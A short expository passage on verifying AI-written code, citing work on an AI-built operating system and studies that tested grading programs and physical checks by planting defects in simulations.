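*TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, also recommends combining several kinds of oracle. When code reads back data that it wrote, the data can match even if the code is wrong, so the paper advises comparing the code with code that the agent did not write. Starting the whole operating system revealed defects that the tests of the programming tools had missed.

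The checks themselves need testing, both on programs with known errors and on correct ones. To test their grading program, Liu and colleagues planted ten defects in the heat-equation job it had to check. The grading program caught only six at first, partly because of the mistake with numerical precision described earlier. After they set the required precision in advance, it caught all ten and still accepted three harmless changes. They would have missed the grading program's faults if they had tried it only on a correct program.

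Testing the checking code alone can overstate how many errors it will catch in a full simulation. When Taverniers and colleagues fed wrong numbers directly to their physical checks, the checks caught all 15 violations and raised no false alarms on correct values. The same checks missed two of the seven defects planted in complete simulations, because the errors didn't affect the numbers the checks examined.
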